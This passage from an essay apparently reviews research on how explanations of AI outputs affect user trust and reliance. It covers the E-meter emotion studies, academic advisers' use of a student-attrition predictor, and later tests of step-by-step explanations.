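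| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Reasoning traces appear to have been informative in Palod and colleagues' experiment, although the paper describes both traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative". People who read a full trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. They judged as many answers correctly overall (60.4 per cent) as people who saw arguments on both sides. The paper's measure of false trust, the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for people who saw no explanation. Two-sided arguments were the only explanation that reduced acceptance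 of wrong answers by more than about a point, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The experiment recorded how familiar each problem was, but did not test whether the effect of an explanation depended on the answer people expected.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) focused on people's agreement with a model's verdicts. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short moral scenario, the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

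Agreement and trust correlated at 0.82 among participants, all of whom saw the reasoning. With the E-meter, by contrast, the link between agreeing with the score and rating the meter as accurate was weak among people who saw the highlighted words. The difference in tasks may explain this. A person can agree with a total of 60 out of 100 and still object to individual words, but someone judging a moral verdict has little to go on except whether it seems right. The reasoning was also an argument for the verdict, so it may have produced some of the agreement. Nobody saw a verdict without reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether the link would have been even stronger without it.

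Park and colleagues concluded that trust mainly reflects agreement with the verdict, not the quality of the reasoning. Quality still had some effect. Average trust was 3.23 out of 7 for intact reasoning, 2.86 when a step was missing, 2.33 when the reasoning contained a contradiction and 2.22 when it contained an invented detail. People reported an error in about two thirds of the cases with a contradiction or an invented detail, but in only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. As with the cats and dogs, explanations reduce trust in a system mainly when people can see that something is wrong with them.

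An explanation can also lower trust without changing what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that splits a language model's answers about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. Twenty-six people used both this tool and an ordinary interface. They trusted the model less with the tool (by 0.44 standard deviations) but relied on its answers about as much. The researchers suggest that the average may combine two groups, people who valued being able to check the answers and people who were put off by the model's errors. This is very close to Springer and Whittaker's claim, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the published averages do not show two such groups.

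Springer and Whittaker's idea was to explain only when a result violates expectations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports a similar test, in which supporting explanations appeared only when a user's trust was low. This made people less likely to reject good advice. In one task, showing explanations every time made low-trust users reject more good advice, possibly because they had by then seen many misleading explanations. In two others, constant explanations helped when trust was low but not overall, which the researchers took as a sign that people who already trusted the system were relying on the explanations too heavily.

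## Explaining on request: follow-up studies and a system in use

People may like the idea of an explanation more than they like having one on screen. In the first of two further E-meter studies, Springer and Whittaker had each participant use both versions. They recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk and dropped 26 because of their answers to open-ended questions, leaving 74. Participants first watched animations of both versions reacting to filler Latin text, so that they couldn't judge the meter by its treatment of particular English words. They then predicted how accurate each version would be for them. On average they expected more of the word-level version, by 4.57 to 4.24 on a seven-point scale. (The paper prints this test as t = 5.452 with p = 0.022, which fits only if 5.452 is an F value, the square of t.)

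Participants then wrote about an emotional experience with each version. Half of them started with the gauge alone. When asked which version they would use again, 37 chose the word-level one and 37 chose the document-level one. Trust and perceived accuracy did not differ detectably between the versions. Neither did workload, measured with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels.

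An even split could mean that participants held strong opposite views, or that the 74 of them hardly cared. Participants had rated both their own text and the meter's reading of it after each session, so Springer and Whittaker could have checked whether those who disagreed with the score were the ones who preferred highlighting. This would have nearly repeated the 41-person experiment with almost twice as many people, but they did not report such a check. They found that perceived accuracy after use predicted people's choices about 70 per cent of the time. Since participants wrote separately with each version, some may have preferred whichever one scored their text well.

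Thirteen participants complained that the highlighting was distracting, although the workload scores did not show this. One would have minded it less "if I could turn it on and off". Another strongly objected to the meter marking "isolated", the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant.

### When people look at an explanation

The second study, reported in Springer's dissertation, measured how long people looked at the highlighting. Fifty-three people each used the E-meter twice, mostly with only the gauge visible. The program stopped them three times per text, about a third of the way through, at two thirds and near the end. Each time it asked how far the current reading was from their own view, then automatically showed the highlighting until they pressed a button to carry on writing. Because the question came first, the highlighting could not have influenced the first answer,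 whereas it might have in the 41-person experiment.

Each point of expectation violation was associated with about 7 per cent more viewing time, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 1 to 14 per cent. At the maximum violation of three points, the increase was 23 per cent. The intercept of Springer's model corresponds to a typical viewing time of 3.8 seconds for someone who agreed with the meter, assuming that the program recorded milliseconds (seconds would give over an hour). The largest disagreement therefore added only about 0.9 seconds.

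People spent much longer on the first viewing than on any other, and most said it had improved their understanding. Later viewings had a more neutral effect overall, though a fair number of people still learned something. By the end, Springer judged that 52 of the 53 had an accurate mental model. His standard was generous. In one of the models he quotes as accurate, the meter uses the "frequency and ratio" of key words, which is close to the theory that failed for participant 8.

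Springer took the longer viewing times as a sign that the highlighting helped people who did not understand the score. Those people may just as well have been puzzled, or checking more words. Everyone in the study saw highlighting, so the results cannot show whether it raised or lowered perceived accuracy.

### Advisers and students at risk of leaving

Springer then studied a system with real consequences, a commercial tool that predicts which students will not return the following autumn. He interviewed 17 academic advisers about it at a large university on the US west coast. The advisers had been using other parts of the same software for up to three years, but the university had not yet given them the predictions.

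The tool uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of 60 features into a probability that the student will return. The features include grades, credits attempted and whether the student comes from abroad. Students with a predicted chance above 66 per cent count as low-risk, those between 33 and 66 per cent as moderate, and those below 33 per cent as high-risk. A link next to the score opens an explanation, which sorts the main features into negative, neutral and positive influences.

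Advisers typically looked up four or five students, often ones they knew well, and compared each score with what they had expected. One adviser expected a high-risk score for a student the tool rated low-risk. The explanation gave the student's international status as a key factor. The adviser, who had assumed the student was domestic and had entered as a first-year, then accepted the score, saying, "But he's international, so it makes sense."

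Another adviser agreed with a student's moderate score, then saw that the explanation listed the student's first-term grade average as 3.3. The adviser thought it was closer to 1.8 and began to doubt the tool's data, but acknowledged that the 3.3 might include credits from a previous college.

These two cases resemble the two halves of the E-meter result, but an adviser is more likely to be wrong about a student than a writer is about their own feelings. The first explanation corrected the adviser's mistake about the student. The second may have exposed a mistake in the tool's data, in which case the adviser's loss of confidence was useful.

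Advisers were eager to open the explanation when a score surprised them, but the interviewer often had to prompt them when it did not. So in ordinary work, the adviser who agreed with the moderate score might never have seen the 3.3.

The interviews also revealed problems that could not arise when the explanation consisted of coloured words. The vendor had built some features by combining others, such as "average outcome in credit range", which reflects how many students at the same stage stay enrolled. Advisers struggled to work out what these features meant, and they wanted to know how many failing grades made a feature count as negative. Some thought about students in terms of milestones that the tool ignored. One was alarmed that the tool rated a student entering a fifth year without a declared major as only a moderate risk.

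Interviews on a real system can thus show what experts check and what they find missing, but not how often explanations reassure or unsettle people, especially when the advisers chose the students and the interviewer prompted some of the viewings. There was no comparison group without explanations. The students had not yet stayed or left, so no one could tell which predictions were wrong, and an adviser may have accepted a bad prediction because of its explanation. Springer also studied only the advisers' first impressions. About 42 per cent of them wanted the university to adopt the predictions and a quarter did not, partly because of privacy worries that a better explanation would not necessarily settle.

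### Explaining in steps, or only after a surprise

Springer and Whittaker's main design proposal came from a participant who wanted more explanation. During the 12-student sessions, participant 11 pressed the button that revealed the coloured words, then wanted to press it again and get "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". The researchers suggested progressive disclosure, which means giving a simple result first and more explanation in steps, each when the user asks. The idea comes from interface design, where early word processors hid advanced controls from beginners. For the E-meter, Springer and Whittaker described the following steps:

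1. The user sees only the gauge.
2. The first press of the button brings up a sentence saying that the score comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
3. The second press highlights a few words that have a large effect and that the model scores with high confidence.
4. The third press reveals more of the words that contributed.
5. Further presses give details of how the researchers collected the data, or a summary of the model.

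Explaining on request follows Grice's rule about how much to say. A system that did this would show details like Kizilcec's raw grades only when someone asked for them. The advisers' requests fit this pattern, since several wanted definitions of particular features. Springer added that users should be able to ask more specific questions, such as why a student's risk is lower than expected, instead of getting the same table every time.

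He also saw two weaknesses in waiting for users to request an explanation. They may wrongly believe they already understand the system, or they may give up on it after a surprise without asking.

The alternative is to explain only when a user's expectation has been violated, which Springer and Whittaker called selective transparency in their symposium paper. They did not say how a program would detect a violation. In the dissertation, Springer suggested explaining predictions close to a decision boundary, where a small change in the data would put the case in another category. In the advisers' tool, this would mean explaining the prediction for a student with a 65 per cent chance of returning, just short of the low-risk category.

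However, closeness to a boundary is a poor guide to surprise. It identifies cases where the model could easily have given a different answer, but predictions far from any boundary can surprise users just as much. The adviser who mistook an international student for a domestic one would have been surprised however far the prediction was from a boundary. The E-meter has no categories, so it has no boundary. Asking people directly, as in the 53-person study, is more reliable but interrupts them.

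*Adjust for Trust* gives another reason to wait until trust is low before explaining. It argues that doubtful users will examine an explanation critically, while other users tend to believe a plausible one without checking it. The explanations it discusses are written arguments for an answer, which are harder to check than the E-meter's colours.

### Trust that the system has not earned

Both proposals hide errors from satisfied users. Springer and Whittaker saw this as partly an advantage, writing that people may benefit from simple feedback that at first "hides potential system errors". But people may then trust a system for abilities it does not have. In the 74-person study, 24 per cent of those who preferred the document-level version, or about nine people, said they liked it because they thought it took the context of their writing into account. One thought that it "takes into account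 everything you are writing". Both versions used the same model, which could not take context into account.

These people had also used the word-level version and seen the program score individual words. They seem to have decided that the other version was a different, cleverer program, an understandable guess when only one version colours the words.

Springer and Whittaker acknowledged part of the problem, saying that designers should correct users' false beliefs. They added that where errors have serious consequences, designers must draw attention to them, and a medical system may need to prompt doctors to question its predictions. For consumer products, they were willing to let people keep a rough picture of how the system works. They also noted that an inaccurate belief can sometimes help, since falsely telling people their stress is low has had beneficial effects. Springer later made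 a similar distinction, saying that a persuasive explanation may do little harm in content recommendations, because decisions are easy to reverse, while people in student advising need explanations that let them check the system.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the stakes depend on how people use a system. The same emotion score could be a curiosity on a web page or the basis for advice in a mental-health app. Springer and Whittaker themselves expected that people who thought such a system was accurate would be more likely to act on its recommendations. Someone who believes that the meter takes context into account could then follow advice based on a misreading of "not thrilled".

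A more basic problem is that neither proposal can correct a satisfied user's false theory. A person who likes the score and thinks the meter understands context has no reason to press the button, and the program has no violation to detect.

As a partial remedy, Springer recommended explaining early in use as well as after a violation, because people in the 53-person study learned most from the first viewing. For tools like the advisers', he proposed a guided introduction that shows contrasting students from each risk category. The E-meter could always display the sentence that appears on the first press of the button, with a warning that the meter ignores context. This would address those nine people's mistaken belief without colouring every word, but the E-meter studies did not test it.

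An introduction would not be enough where individual mistakes have serious consequences, because it cannot reveal a wrong grade in one student's record. Advisers would have to open the explanation for every student, or at least for a random sample that included students whose scores looked right.

### Recent tests of staged explanation

Springer and Whittaker left testing the step-by-step button to future work. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested a similar idea with 32 people and a tool that recommends real estate. Each person saw either a summary or a detailed account of the data behind the tool, presented either all at once or in steps. Participants then rated their workload and wrote a critique of the tool, which was scored for accuracy, specificity and whether it identified problems with the data.

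Presenting the detailed explanation in steps led to the best critiques, with a workload similar to that of the summaries. Showing the same detail all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary did. Presenting the summary in steps made little difference, presumably because there was little to divide. People found the summaries most comfortable, but this did not help them evaluate the tool.

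This bears on the worry about hidden errors because the study measured how well people criticised the system as well as how much they liked it. Explaining in steps need not conceal problems if people go through the steps. But these participants were asked to review an explanation, and a satisfied user might stop at the first screen. With only about eight people per version, a comparison of two versions would reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. The study's published summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

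In *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, Muralidhar (2025) designed staged explanations for two existing products. Thirty people took part in a study of Notion.ai, which generates text, and 50 in a study of Docus.ai, which helps with medical diagnosis. Eight doctors and eight medical students also commented on the medical prototypes. The feedback was favourable, and Muralidhar concluded that explanations should come gradually and in small pieces, in an order that brings the user's mental model closer to how the system works.

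Favourable feedback is weak evidence that people understood the systems better or trusted them more appropriately, because people in the real-estate study were most comfortable with the less useful summaries. Muralidhar also found reasons for caution besides overloading the user. Too much detail about a text generator could help someone game it, and specific information about an illness could carry risks for a patient who reads it.
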